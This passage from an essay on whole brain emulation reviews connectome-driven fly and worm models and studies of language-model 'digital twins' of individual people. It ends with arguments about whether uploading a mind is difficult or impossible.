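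Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington replied with a deliberately absurd experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained a separate network to translate between the two. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. Only the translator was trained, and it was powerful enough to turn almost any varying signal into steps.

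Reviewers of the experiment pointed out that Brunton's team hadn't tested whether a random or shuffled network would do equally well. One added that worms crawl using rhythmic signals, so the worm's wiring may have helped produce the walking, and that a task such as navigating by sight might be harder to fake. The experiment also differed from Eon's fly, whose walking controllers were already trained. But both cases show that realistic movement is poor evidence of a realistic brain when another trained component could have produced it.

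Later work in 2026 removed part of that objection. In June, *Nature* published a connectome that covers a fly's brain and nerve cord together. Rachel Wilson, one of the neuroscientists behind it, describes the earlier maps as "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) then reported behaviour from an untrained model of this map. This result is harder to dismiss than a walking sphinx, because the behaviour can't be attributed to a trained translator. However, Muñoz Arias (2026) found in *The cyborg fly* that when engineered actuators moved the body, reflexes survived but coordination needed stand-ins.

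A complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September, after ten years of work, including 44 person-years of proofreading. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) reports that a graduate student took two days, with help from GPT-6 Astra, to connect it to a fly in the video game Minecraft. Other people soon had fly brains playing Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) examines the demonstrations whose code he could find and concludes that most lack a complete loop from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on one piece of music and barely used its eyes. So AI can now do much of the programming for a brain model in days, but it can't yet supply the missing measurements.

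### Copies learned from words

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil presents a thought experiment about an exact electronic copy of a person, which he calls "You 2". He expects rougher copies much sooner, built from the texts, recordings and pictures that people leave behind. He has already helped make a chatbot that answers questions with passages from the writings of his father, who died in 1970.

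Language models make this kind of copy easy to attempt, and social scientists have tested how good the results are. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave a language model each transcript and had it answer a large social survey as the interviewee would. The participants also took the survey themselves twice, two weeks apart.

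The model's copies matched participants' answers about 69% of the time. Participants matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, so the researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported that the copies were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Copies given only facts such as age, sex and political views scored 71% on the same measure, so the interviews closed about half of the gap between those copies and the participants' own consistency. The interview-based copies did worse, at 66%, in predicting what people would do in economic games such as sharing money with a stranger.

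A larger series of tests produced weaker results. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University built digital twins of members of a panel of about 2,000 Americans, each of whom had answered more than 500 questions. They compared the twins' answers with the people's in 19 new studies. The twins were about 75% accurate, but generic characters based only on demographic facts were about as accurate. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.2, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

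Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because people often agree. If 80 out of 100 people choose the same answer, a program that predicts that answer for everyone is right 80% of the time but contains no information about any of them. A copy of a particular person has to give her answers even where they differ from other people's. In the Columbia studies, personal details raised the correlation and the twins beat some standard statistical methods, so they captured something about individuals, but they were far from being able to substitute for those people.

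Better language models may help, but they will still have too little information about the person. By the earlier rough figure of five bits a word, a 6,500-word interview contains about 4 kilobytes. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second, everything a person does while awake over an 80-year life comes to about 2 gigabytes. A human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so even a complete record of someone's behaviour could not determine them all.

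A good reply is that people have a great deal in common, so a model that already describes people in general needs to learn only how a particular person differs. This is presumably why two hours of conversation achieved as much as it did. But those differences include private memories, many of which never affect what the person says or does while being recorded. A learned copy would have to leave those memories out or invent them.

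A model can also predict what people do without working as they do. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than most specialised theories of human behaviour. Critics led by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers then gave it a memory test and reported that it could repeat 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Centaur behaves like a person within the range of its training, but its behaviour outside that range reflects how the model itself works. Zanichelli and colleagues predict the same failure for the model trained on a diary.

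For some purposes these differences won't matter. A company that wants to know how customers will react to a new price can average over many twins, and a family may find comfort in a chatbot that sounds like a grandmother. Someone who expects to go on living as software needs much more, including a copy that can learn from new experience and change as she would have. Language models can't yet learn this way reliably, and no survey has tested whether a copy changes as the original person would.

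### Difficulty and impossibility

Hendricks and Marcello Ienca, a professor of neuroethics at the Technical University of Munich, think uploading is impossible. In *Transhumanism "bullshit" is hindering legit neurotech research, experts warn*, Maruccia reports their reaction to Musk's suggestion that Neuralink might one day upload a person's memories into a robot. Hendricks says, "Biology doesn't work like a computer." Ienca mainly objects that such ideas distort the scientific debate and draw attention away from medical devices that help patients.

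Hendricks's remark is a good answer to Musk. A computer keeps its files separate from its processor, so anyone can copy them to another machine. In a brain, the synapses that store a memory also do the processing, and nobody has found anything like a file to transfer. A list of synapse strengths would be useless in another robot's electronics without the rest of the brain.

Whole brain emulation would copy the brain's whole mechanism, so it doesn't require the brain to work like a computer. It requires only that a computer can calculate what the brain does closely enough, as computers already do for bridges and chemical reactions. Landgrebe and Smith's argument that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a mind is more relevant here than it was to human-level AI, because a copy of a particular person has to reproduce that person's brain, not just perform the same tasks. But they also have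 to show that the missing measurements can't be obtained, and the failures so far show only that nobody has obtained them.

Defenders of emulation can fairly say that the worm shows emulation is difficult, not that it is impossible. Their reply is more convincing for mapping than for recording, because physics may prevent anyone from following every neuron in a living human brain. Recording every neuron will be unnecessary if wiring and molecular labels turn out to determine what each cell does. Otherwise, even a perfect map could be insufficient for emulating a human brain.

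An experiment on worms with only 302 neurons could begin to settle whether a scan can capture what an individual has learned, but nobody has yet done it. Researchers could train one worm to avoid a smell that others like, scan it and an untrained worm, and build a model of each without using any records of how the two had behaved. If only the trained worm's model avoided the smell, the scan would have captured something that worm had learned.
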